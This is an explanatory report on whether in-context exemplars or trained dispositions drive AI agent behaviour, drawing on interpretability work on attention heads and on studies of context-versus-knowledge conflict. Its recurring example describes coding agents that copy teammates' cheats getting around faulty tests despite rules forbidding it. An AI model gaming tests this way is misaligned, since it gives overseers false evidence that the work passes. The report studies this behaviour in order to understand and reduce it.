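# How Far Examples in Context, Rather Than Trained Dispositions, Drive the Behavior of AI Agents

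## What an agent reads and what its training has fixed

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. It does this using numbers called weights, which are set during training. A language-model agent is a language model combined with software that carries out the actions the model writes, such as opening a file or running a search, and gives the results back to the model.

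An agent's behavior depends on its weights, which training has fixed, and its context. The context is everything the model reads before it produces its next output: instructions, messages, tool results, retrieved records and its own earlier steps. It often contains examples of someone doing a similar job, and language models imitate well. So when an agent cuts corners, it may have learned that tendency in training, or it may be imitating examples in its context. The cause determines whether the remedy is more training or control over what the agent reads.

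### The loop

*DUCTILE* (2026), a paper on agents in engineering work, uses a definition that has recently become popular, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Suppose someone asks an agent to repair a program. The model reads the request and a list of available tools, then writes a call to run the program's tests. The software runs them and adds the output to the text. The model reads the whole text again, including its own call and the result, and writes its next call. This repeats until the model picks the action that means "done". *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) describes this cycle under its common name, ReAct. The model's weights stay the same throughout, so anything the agent remembers from one step to the next must be in the text.

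Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, put one step of the loop into a formula:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, *I* for the standing instruction, $o_t$ for what the agent observes at step *t*, and $m_t$ for what it retrieves from memory. The policy $\pi_\theta$ uses these to assign probabilities to actions, and the agent samples its action $a_t$ according to those probabilities. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions on one task.

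Because an agent samples its actions at random, two copies of one model can act differently on the same assignment. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the model (a set of weights) from the instance (those weights plus a particular text in context). In the experiment behind this distinction, several instances started from each of 30 contexts, reasoned, and then gave a probability. The reasoning an instance had already written typically explained about half the variance in the answers to a given context.

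### Where exemplars come in

An exemplar is a worked example of behavior, included in the context, that the model can imitate. A finished program whose author wrote the tests before the code is an exemplar, while "Write the tests before the code" is an instruction and "the tests are in this folder" is a fact.

The most familiar exemplars are those in the prompt, where a user or developer puts a few solved cases before the new one. Each case is called a "shot", as in "16-shot prompt". An agent also produces exemplars as it works. At step forty, its context contains the thirty-nine earlier steps unless the software trims them. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) treats keeping the full history as standard practice and compares it with keeping only the last five tool calls. Exemplars can also come from agent memory, a store of past material from which the agent retrieves items as it works.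 Luo and colleagues distinguish stores of raw trajectories, corrected notes, and general rules. A raw trajectory is an exemplar in the full sense, while a rule distilled from fifty trajectories is closer to an instruction.

The remaining source is other agents' work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents a file listing their teammates' submissions. Each programming problem came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and the instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests. Some of the listed submissions did so anyway. This report uses the experiment as a running example because Vaid varied it in enough ways to separate several explanations of the same behavior.

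### What training fixes

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict how documents continue, using an enormous body of text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, stresses that to continue a story or a forum thread well, a model has to represent the beliefs, aims and manners of the people in it. After pretraining, the model can write a great many characters. Post-training then uses dialogues between a user and an assistant to adjust the weights so that the assistant's replies are helpful, accurate and within the developer's rules. According to the essay, post-training mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from those the model can already write. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is.

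Examples in context can do part of what post-training does. Marks and colleagues recall an early method for making a model that had only been pretrained act as an assistant. Fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant were placed before the user's question, and the model continued the text. Post-training gives the model a similar character without the samples.

A trained disposition is a tendency that training has fixed in the weights, seen in how the model behaves when no exemplar pushes it either way. In-context learning is a change in behavior that the context causes while the weights stay the same. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, use the term in its original sense of learning a task from examples alone. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) argues for a wider sense that covers every way a model adapts to the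 text in its context, with learning from a few examples as one narrow case. The wider sense suits agents better because they read much besides examples. Context copying, the part of in-context learning at issue here, is behaving as the exemplars in the context do when the model would have behaved differently without them.

Even without examples to copy, an agent never works from an empty context. In Vaid's experiments, 4 of 68 agents cheated when the team's record was empty. Among agents working alone who read one added sentence, saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Neither group had an exemplar. An agent's disposition always depends on the wording of the task, so a comparison of behavior with and without an exemplar has to keep that wording fixed.

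### Five things that look like copying

Suppose an agent reads a teammate's program that gets around a test, then submits its own program that does the same. At least five processes could explain the similarity.

An agent that follows the examples in its context may simply be copying their text. Researchers can test for this by keeping the examples' words but removing their relevance to the task. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) did this for translation. The context held several sentence pairs, including one whose source sentence paraphrased the sentence to be translated. Malu and colleagues then shuffled the translations so that none was next to its own source. A model that attends to the pairing gives the incorrect translation now next to the paraphrase, while a model that copies blindly may give any of the others. The arrangement is unnatural, and Malu and colleagues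 offer it only as a stress test. In Vaid's first experiment, all the agents that cheated wrote original code, which is evidence against simple copying there.

The exemplars may instead have helped the model identify the task. Film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative" indicate that the task is to judge sentiment, which the model could already do. Pan and colleagues isolated this effect by assigning the labels at random, so that the pairings carried no information and any accuracy above chance had to come from recognizing the task. With eight examples, the smallest GPT-3 model, which has 350 million weights, still beat chance by about ten points. Neither larger models nor more examples improved much on this.

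An agent can also gain a method it lacked. Pan and colleagues tested for new learning by replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, so the model could learn what each symbol meant only from the example pairs. Accuracy then rose with model size and with the number of examples. They concede that the model might still be matching the symbols to concepts it already had, which would be an advanced form of recognition. The comparable experiment for the coding agent is to show it the trick with no author and no sign of approval. When Vaid did this with agents working alone, cheating rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. One would also want to tell the model to get around the test without showing it an example, because a model that can do so already had the method.

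Another possibility is that the model infers what kind of character is speaking. Programmers who cheat on tests are on average less scrupulous than those who don't, and a model that learned to write characters may continue the text as such a person would. A change in its answers to questions unrelated to programming would suggest this, because learning a new method or understanding the task better would not affect those answers. Another test is to keep the behavior the same but change what it implies about its author. Marks and colleagues discuss such a case from training, in which models trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people, but not when the training prompts had explicitly asked for insecure code, in which case writing it was no evidence of malice.

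Finally, the exemplar may work as permission. The model would already know the trick and the rule, and would infer from the record that nobody enforces the rule. One can test this by changing only the exemplar's recorded outcome. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The 30 of 68 agents who cheated after reading the acceptance sentence also support this explanation, since they had approval but no example to imitate. But most agents still copied the exemplar after the audit line was added, so permission was not the only cause. Vaid suggests that the record also supplied a method.

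These five processes can operate at the same time, and the tests cannot cleanly separate their contributions to an action. The tests do show which processes an experiment has not ruled out, which for many experiments is most of the five.

### Crossing models with contexts

The obvious way to measure how much an example in context matters is to hold the model's weights fixed and vary the context. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) keeps the model the same within each setting, changes the instructions, tool descriptions and supporting material around it, and attributes the differences in behavior to the context. That inference is sound for the models tested, but it does not show whether another model would have reacted the same way. Testing that requires holding the context fixed and varying the model, and a crossed design varies both.

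In a hypothetical case, two models each do a task with a rule that is tempting to break, once with no example of rule-breaking in context and once with one.

| Rate of rule-breaking | No exemplar | One exemplar | Effect of the exemplar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 90% | 85 points |
| Model B | 2% | 3% | 1 point |
| Gap between the models | 3 points | 87 points | 84 points |

The exemplar raises rule-breaking by 85 points in A and 1 point in B, an average of 43. Switching from B to A raises it by 3 points without the exemplar and 87 points with it, an average of 45. The exemplar makes nearly all the difference for A and almost none for B, so the similar averages don't mean that either model's behavior is about half context and half training. The most informative number is the interaction, 84 points, which measures how much the exemplar's effect depends on the model. When A breaks the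 rule after reading the exemplar, the exemplar and A's training are both causes, since removing either one would have prevented most of the violations.

The interaction also appears when measured in odds. The exemplar multiplies A's odds of breaking the rule by 171 and B's by about 1.5, so the interaction does not only reflect the choice of scale, even though B starts so close to zero.

The averages also depend on which models are tested. If a third model that behaves exactly like B were added, the exemplar's average effect would drop from 43 points to 29, though A and the exemplar would be unchanged. Shares of variance likewise depend on the conditions a study compares. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) varied two parts of the context, crossing three task narratives (medical, IT and crime settings) with ten personas. It found that the narrative explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variance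 in how agents gathered information as the persona did. The ratio would presumably have been much smaller if all three narratives had been set in hospitals.

Real results show the same pattern as the invented table. In Vaid's experiments, one accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 9% to 86%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained such a cheat. A similar difference appears in ordinary work. *Less Context, Better Agents* reports that GPT-5 stalled on long tasks when there was no simulated user to answer its questions, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried on without one.

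*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) used a crossed design to compare the same model before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches it to follow requests. The contexts contained false claims rather than examples, such as the claim that a famous footballer plays basketball. When the claim was one terse sentence, the pretrained version of a small Llama model went along with it 67.5% of the time and the tuned version 26.3%. When the same claim came as a coherent passage with supporting detail, the figures were 98.3% and 95.4%. Tuning therefore lowered the rate by 41.2 percentage points for terse claims but only 2.9 points for passages, so a study that tested only one format would misjudge how much tuning makes models harder to mislead.

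### Why the two sources are not independent

How strongly a model responds to its context is a product of training, and developers can change it, sometimes without meaning to. The table may therefore make the weights and the context look more separate than they are. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this division by treating the trained tendency as a prior belief and exemplars as evidence.

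Malu and colleagues found that the choice of examples in training, which many developers treat as a detail, affects how much a model relies on its context and how much on its weights. They trained models on tasks with a few solved examples in each context. Models trained with randomly chosen examples steadily lost the ability to use a helpful one. Models trained with examples similar to the target kept that ability, but they learned less of the task in their weights and became more prone to blind copying. Mixing random and similar examples avoided both problems.

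Ordinary post-training can also make models worse at using some kinds of examples. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes examples that call up a skill the model already has from examples that must override its expectations, such as one person's survey answers, from which the model must predict that person's next answer. On tasks of the second kind, instruction-tuned models did significantly worse than their pretrained versions in 35 of 76 comparisons and better in 7. On general skills, they did worse in only 2 of 24. The researchers guess that tuning leaves models with priors too strong for a handful of examples to shift.

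A model's default behavior and its responsiveness to context can also change independently. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models toward one side of value questions such as individualism against collectivism. The trained side soon dominated the models' ordinary answers. With more training, the models also stopped taking the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer that side would give, rather than because they refused. A little further training on identifying that answer raised both this ability and the ability to take the other side on instruction from near zero to above 90%, while the default stayed largely where it was. The study steered models with instructions, so the result applies to exemplars only by analogy. Still, it means that two models that behave the same in a neutral context may differ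 greatly in how far a context can change their behavior.

The balance between context and training can reverse within a single training run. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to label handwritten characters, with two labeled characters in each context. To see which source the network relied on, they swapped the two labels. Early in training it followed the swapped labels, and much later it gave the labels it had learned in training, provided they appeared somewhere in the context. Its second layer hardly changed during the switch, and the same components that had helped it copy labels from the context later helped it recall labels from its weights.

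## How a transformer copies from its context

The two strategies in Singh and colleagues' network shared components called attention heads, which move information from one place in the text to another. Research on these heads shows how a model can imitate an example, and why the context's influence depends on what the model learned in training. Most of this evidence comes from small models that read a few short sentences and recall a fact, such as the capital of a country. None of the studies below traced the heads of a frontier agent while it chose an action, so they offer possible explanations of copying in agents but don't measure it.

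### Attention heads

Most large language models today are transformers, which are neural networks built from a stack of layers. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, which every layer revises. After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state of the latest token to compute a score, called a logit, for each token that could come next. It then converts these scores into probabilities. Raising a token's logit by 2.3 multiplies its odds by about ten.

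Each layer contains several attention heads, along with a block of neurons that processes every position separately. Llama-3.1-8B, a model that appears in several of these studies, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all. A head compares the hidden state at the current position with those at earlier positions and gives each of them a share of its attention. It then adds a mixture of information from those positions to the current hidden state:

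$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} W h_j$$

Here $h_i$ is the hidden state at position *i*, $a_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j*, and *W* is a matrix fixed by training. The attention shares change with the text, but the rule for computing them also comes from training. The model has therefore learned to copy from its context.

Researchers usually find out what a head contributes by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zero or with its average. They then see how the model's predictions change.

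### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two heads in different layers that produces this behavior. If a model has read the five tokens "red 7 blue 4 red", the circuit raises the probability that it predicts "7" next, because "7" followed "red" earlier.

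| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | red | 7 | blue | 4 | red |
| Record of the preceding token | none | red | 7 | blue | 4 |
| Induction head's attention from position 5 | low | high | low | low | low |

In an early layer, a previous-token head writes a record of the preceding token into each position. Position 2 then holds its own token, "7", and the record that "red" preceded it. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "red", with these records. It finds the match at position 2, so it puts most of its attention there. It copies "7" forward, raising its logit as the next token. If the model writes "7", the same procedure then raises the logit of "blue", so the circuit can repeat whole passages.

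The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by how they behave on repeated random sequences. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, turn this definition into a score by feeding a model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice in a row. A head's score is the share of its attention during the repetition that falls on the token that followed the current token the first time.

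Literal repetition could explain why an agent pastes a teammate's code, but little else that agents do. Olsson and colleagues proposed that related circuits also match tokens that are similar but not identical, and that these looser matches account for most in-context learning in large models. In their experiments, induction heads formed during a short stretch early in training, just when the models became much better at using earlier text. Changing the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time also changed when the improvement came. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced the models' use of context. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational, and Olsson and colleagues presented their case as inconclusive.

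### Function-vector heads

Suppose the context contains the pairs "hot, cold" and "tall, short", followed by "big". The answer, "small", is not in the text, so no head can copy it. The model has to work out from the pairs that the task is to give opposites. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of such a task.

Yin and Steinhardt identify these heads in three steps, using a method from earlier work. They average a head's output over many prompts that each demonstrate the task with ten correct pairs. Next they shuffle the answers, so that the pairs no longer demonstrate anything useful. Finally they replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt with the average and measure the change in the probability of the correct answer *y*:

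$$S_{FV} = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, output replaced}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

A high score means the head's average output helps the model do the task without valid examples. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads. When Yin and Steinhardt added it to the hidden states a third of the way through the layers, most of their models regained most of the accuracy they had lost from shuffling.

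Yin and Steinhardt then compared the two kinds of heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters (weights). The top 2% of heads by each score did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the scores were correlated, and heads of either kind typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other kind's score. Ablating the top induction heads could therefore also remove some of the function-vector mechanism.

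In the first round of ablations, which ignored this problem, removing induction heads or function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing function-vector heads reduced it the most. In the second round, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, accuracy then fell only slightly, about as much as when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap grew with model size. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

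Much of the apparent conflict between this result and that of Olsson and colleagues comes from what each team measured. Yin and Steinhardt counted correct answers after ten examples. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. When Yin and Steinhardt used that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as model size increased. Both mechanisms can operate on an agent's context, which is a long record with many repeated strings and may also contain worked examples.

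The two mechanisms also seem to be related in training. In the Pythia models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores at first and lost them later. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function-vector head become an induction head. They conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more abstract function-vector mechanism. They also consider that some heads may implement both mechanisms, but this fits poorly with their finding that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts performance.

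The agents that copied a cheat in Vaid's first experiment wrote original code, so they copied what the exemplar did rather than its wording. Function-vector heads show that a model can carry information about what an example does separately from its text. But research on these heads has used tasks with short answers, such as a capitalized word or the next item in a series. It is not yet known whether models use the same mechanism to copy a strategy like getting around a faulty test.

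### Active heads and necessary heads

A head can score high on a copying test even if the model doesn't need it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction heads through the training data and then tested whether the models depended on them. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, some only on natural text and others also on snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. The chance that a snippet would accompany a piece of text fell steadily from 50% at the start of training to zero. Models of the same size received the same number of training updates.

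At the two smaller sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear two or three layers earlier, but at 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had earlier and higher peaks. Scores on standard benchmarks barely differed at any size. On a set of tasks like those used to study function vectors, the largest natural-text model did clearly better than its counterparts.

Sabry and Belz then ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. At 1 billion parameters, this lowered the natural-text model's score on those tasks by 19.5% and the score of the model trained on repeated snippets by 14.5%. Removing the same number of random heads lowered the scores by 4.0% and 2.6%. At 0.13 billion parameters, ablating induction heads affected the two models more unequally, with drops of 22.6% and 4.9%, but removing random heads raised the scores by 17.0% and 7.3%, so results from the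 smallest models are noisy.

Sabry and Belz conclude that the snippets produced redundant copying heads, whereas natural text produced fewer heads that mattered more. The snippets also displaced some natural text, which may explain part of the difference. The drops do not conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's result, because Sabry and Belz did not exclude heads that also act as function-vector heads from ablation. For studies of agents, this means that copying activity inside a model does not establish that copying caused the model's action, and that ablation is a better test.

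### Tokens that become likelier by appearing

A token can also gain probability just because it occurred earlier. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this contextual entrainment. In one prompt, putting the word "Promotion" before a question about the color of mangoes on the inside made "Promotion" a more likely answer. Entrainment doesn't require the preceding token to recur, as copying by an induction head does. Niu and colleagues found it in all five models they tested, which had up to 13 billion parameters and included one tuned to follow instructions.

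The distracting tokens typically started with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The context raised these by a factor of 10 to 100, which often still left them small. The effect also depends on meaning. A false statement, such as that Japan is in Africa, distracted the models more than a true one, and a related statement could even help. Llama-3.1-8B favored words such as "love" and "football" to complete a sentence about "the language of" Argentina until a sentence about the language of Russia made the intended sense clear.

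To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B an on-off switch and optimized the switches to weaken entrainment while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, turning off 36 was enough. The wrong capital ranked about 1,757th on average among the possible next tokens without a distracting context, and about 38th with one. With the context still there but the 36 heads off, it fell back to about 1,290th. The right capital ranked first on average in all these conditions, so on this test entrainment reduced its lead but didn't put the wrong capital ahead.

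The model could also still learn from examples. With the heads turned off, its scores on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation fell by at most about 3%. Repeating earlier tokens and learning from examples therefore depend, at least largely, on different heads.

Niu and colleagues found a different set of heads for each kind of fact, from 30 for the languages of countries to 110 for products and their makers. They inferred that entrainment heads are specific to a relation, such as the one between a country and its capital. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) revised this conclusion. Zheng and Shi's distracting sentences were true statements about something else, such as a sentence naming Tokyo as Japan's capital before a question about China's. They searched for the 80 most useful heads to turn off, once for each of 19 relations and once for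 a mixture of all 19.

Their measure uses the right answer's lead over the distracting one, in logits. If the distracting sentence reduces the lead by *D*, and turning off a set of heads then increases it by Δ, the recovery is

$$R = \frac{\Delta}{D}$$

A recovery of 1 means the ablation exactly undoes the harm, and a higher value means it overshoots. Average recovery was 1.46 for heads from the mixed search and 1.40 for heads from searches on the relation being tested. Of the 80 heads in the mixed set, 75 also turned up in at least one single-relation search. Heads that single-relation searches rarely found had a recovery of 0.08.

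These results point to a shared core of heads that make earlier tokens available for reuse. But a set of heads found on one relation still worked best on that relation, and better on similar relations than on dissimilar ones. Turning off the shared core harmed ordinary factual completion less than turning off the narrower sets did on average. Zheng and Shi repeated the main experiments on two other models of about 7 billion parameters. Their prompts followed fixed templates with one-token answers, and they calculated recovery only where the distracting sentence had clearly reduced the lead. They suggest, but have not tested, that the shared heads may matter for tool-using agents, whose records contain many true but irrelevant facts.

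### Heads that hold copying back

When the context contradicts something a model learned in training, the stored answer and the stated answer compete to be the next token. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, links this competition to two kinds of heads that Jin and colleagues identified in 2024. Memory heads mainly bring in what the weights contain and context heads what the text states, though both can do other things too. Niu and colleagues object to assigning each head a fixed role, because the heads behind entrainment varied with the kind of fact.

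It is also unclear whether heads that favor the stored answer recall it or only weaken copying, which lets the stored answer through. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, using the small model GPT-2 and the larger Pythia-6.9B. In a typical prompt, they redefined the official language of Australia as Indonesian and then asked for Australia's official language. Unmodified, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 412 of 10,000 such prompts. When the researchers increased the attention of two heads known to favor stored answers tenfold, it gave the true answer to 5,274.

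Campregher and colleagues then replaced the false statements with true ones. Amplifying the heads tenfold still lowered the share of correct answers to below 70% in both models. The heads were therefore suppressing repetition of true statements as well as false ones.

Some of the apparent recall was also copying from elsewhere in the prompt, because the name of the thing asked about often contained the answer. GPT-2 with amplified heads was right on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the rest. The difference was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, which suggests that the larger model relied more on stored facts. So when a model doesn't follow its context, a learned mechanism that suppresses copying may contribute, along with the strength of the stored facts.

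Some of the suppression of copying happens outside the attention heads, though apparently not much. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2025) studied entropy neurons, a small group that affects how concentrated a model's probabilities are while hardly changing the order of the candidates. Disabling 12 of them in Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, caused 0.4% of the answers that had come from the weights to switch to the context, compared with 0.2% for disabling random neurons. The paper found signs of the same role in other models of up to 8 billion parameters, but an effect this small explains little of whether a model answers from its context or its weights.

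### Pushing a model toward copying or recall

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, tried to switch models between recalling an answer and copying one from the context by adding a fixed vector to their hidden states, a technique called activation steering. They gave a model pairs of contexts containing the same false answer. One context in each pair put the answer in an irrelevant sentence, which the model tends to ignore, and the other put it in a direct claim about the subject of the question, which the model tends to copy. The vector is the average hidden state for the irrelevant contexts minus the average for the relevant ones. Adding a positive multiple of it pushes the model toward recall, and a negative multiple toward copying.

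A push with a multiple of 3 was enough to induce copying, and it worked at the subject, the false answer or the last token of the prompt. Restoring recall took a multiple of 30 and worked only at the false answer. By the last token, the model was apparently already relying on the context. The push at the false answer reduced the model's attention to that answer and increased its attention to the subject of the question, but it also made the output noticeably less fluent.

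"Easier" here refers to the strength and placement of the push, not to how often it succeeded. On one set of questions, the strong push restored the stored answer in up to 66% of cases in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, while the weak push induced copying in up to 34%. The prompts may also have favored copying, since they told the models to take the answer from the context whenever it was there. The three models had 1 or 2 billion parameters, and the effects were much weaker in the smallest. The experiment gives some evidence that copying is easier to induce than recall in small models given such instructions, but it does not establish this for larger models.

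### How certainty in the weights lowers context-following

Jeripity Venkata tested much larger models, looking only at their answers, to explain why some earlier studies found that models rely on their stored knowledge while others found that they readily accept whatever a document says. Jeripity Venkata argues that these studies mixed up three situations, or regimes. In single-source updating, the model reads a document and answers, and the quality of the document matters most. In competitive integration, the model's stored answer is already active when the document contradicts it, and the strength of the stored knowledge matters most. In task-appropriate selection, the instructions determine which source the model should use.

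The main experiment used 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works. Jeripity Venkata divided them into three equal groups by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, as a stand-in for how often the fact appeared in a model's training data. Each question had a one-sentence false statement. The model either read it before answering, or answered first and then read that a new source disagreed. In a smaller experiment with 100 of the questions, the model was told to use its own knowledge and ignore the document. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false statement.

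| Model | Statement alone, well-known subjects | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

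When the false statement stood alone, four of the five models followed it almost regardless of how well known the subject was. Once the models had given their own answers, the subject's fame changed how often they followed the statement by 21 to 31 percentage points, except in Gemini. In a regression, each unit increase in the logarithm of page views lowered the odds of following the statement by 31–40%. Gemini's result was less robust.

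Some of this resistance comes from the context rather than the weights. When the model read the false statement, the context also contained its own earlier answer, which contradicted that statement. GPT-5.5 followed the false statement in 98.2% of cases when a single message told it what it had said before, and in 84.0% when the answer appeared as its own earlier turn. But a preference for its own earlier words would not by itself explain why a model defended answers about famous subjects more often than answers about obscure ones.

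Page views are a rough measure of certainty. Without any document, the five models answered 40–62% of the questions correctly, so the "stored answer" was often wrong. The framework's claim about document quality relies on earlier studies, because Jeripity Venkata did not vary how coherent the false statements were.

Instructions had the largest effect. When told to rely on the document alone, every model followed it on essentially all questions. Telling the same models to use their own knowledge lowered the rate by 29 percentage points in DeepSeek and by 94 in GPT-5.5. Under this instruction, the models' certainty still affected how often they followed the document. Llama, for instance, followed the false statement on 55.9% of questions about obscure subjects and 27.3% of those about well-known ones.

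An instruction that works against these documents, which stated facts, may fail against an exemplar, which demonstrates behavior. In Vaid's experiments, GPT-4.1 usually wrote code to get around the tests when the record contained one accepted cheat, even though the instructions forbade it. The three regimes still suggest that exemplars should have the most influence where training left the weakest tendency, and researchers could test this prediction on agents.

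### How training data decide which source a model uses

Training determines how much information a model stores in its weights and whether it learns to look things up in its context. For example, Singh and colleagues trained a small network on 12,800 kinds of handwritten characters, with 20 drawings of each. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize the labels. The context always included a labeled drawing of the character the network had to identify, so it could also look the label up there.

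At first the model looked up the label with an ordinary induction circuit. Heads in the first layer attended to the previous token, which linked each label to the drawing before it. Heads in the second layer then found the matching drawing's label and copied it. The model later switched to memorized labels because the first-layer heads began to attend to the current token instead.

The two strategies competed for the first layer and shared the second, and this sharing helped the network learn to use context. When Singh and colleagues reassigned the labels in every context, which made memorizing useless, the network took a long time to learn anything. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a network that already relied on memorized labels. But once a network had fully learned the memorizing strategy, further training on the original data no longer taught it to look labels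 up. The strategy a network used therefore depended on the order and speed of learning, as well as on which strategy was better in the end.

Singh and colleagues capture this in a simplified model of learning, whose loss, the quantity that training reduces, has the form

$$L = (L_{\text{context}} + \mu)\,L_{\text{weights}} + \alpha C$$

$L_{\text{context}}$ and $L_{\text{weights}}$ measure how far the network is from mastering each strategy, *C* is large when the network maintains both, and α sets the penalty for maintaining both. μ is a penalty on using context. If μ is zero, mastering either strategy can bring the loss to zero, and the network ends up relying on the one it learns faster, which in these experiments was the use of context. If μ is above zero, only the strategy that relies on the weights can bring the loss to zero, so the network eventually comes to rely on that one.

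This suggested a way to make the use of context last. In the original data, the labeled drawing in the context was usually a different drawing of the same character, which made it harder to match to the new one. Singh and colleagues made the two drawings identical, and the small network then kept using its context to the end of training. A 12-layer network trained on longer sequences also showed no sign of a decline in its use of context, although the shift toward the weights is so slow in a network of that size that it was incomplete even with the original data.

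## How many examples it takes to overcome a trained tendency

The small network that Singh and colleagues trained ended up relying on either its context or its weights. A language model usually combines the two. It mostly behaves as trained when its prompt contains only a few examples of behavior that training discouraged, but it follows the examples once there are enough of them. Bigelow and colleagues worked out a formula for how many it takes.

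### The formula

The formula treats the model as choosing between two hypotheses, or concepts. Under concept *c*, the speaker has a certain trait, such as narcissism, and under *c′*, the speaker doesn't. Bayes' rule gives the odds of *c* after the model has read a context *x*:

$$\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} \times \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which come from training. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the context is if the speaker has the trait than if they don't. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the evidence in the context adds to the trained tendency, which is the logarithm of the prior odds (*b* in the formula).

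To find the evidence term, Bigelow and colleagues assume that every answer that conflicts with a concept lowers that concept's log-likelihood by the same amount. If all *N* exemplars show the trait, they all conflict with *c′* and none conflict with *c*. The log-likelihood ratio is then proportional to *N*, so each exemplar counts equally, however many came before it.

Real models respond less to later exemplars. Earlier measurements suggested that the benefit of each further exemplar shrinks as a power of its position in the sequence, so Bigelow and colleagues let the *n*th exemplar contribute $A/n^{\alpha}$. Adding up the contributions gives approximately

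$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{A}{n^{\alpha}} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here γ is the strength of the evidence and α is the discount, which ranges from 0 (no discount) to 1. When α = 0.5, doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples.

The last term covers activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's hidden states. Bigelow and colleagues compute the vector by subtracting the average hidden state for answers that don't fit the trait from the average for answers that do. They assume that the model represents a concept as a direction among its hidden states, nearly at right angles to the directions for other concepts, and that the log odds of the concept rise linearly along that direction. Adding the vector with strength *m* then raises the log odds by *a·m*, whatever the context contains. This has the same effect as changing *b*, so they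 describe steering as a change of prior.

Together, the three terms give the log odds of the demonstrated behavior, whose probability is *p*:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a m$$

The sigmoid function converts log odds into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a m)}}$$

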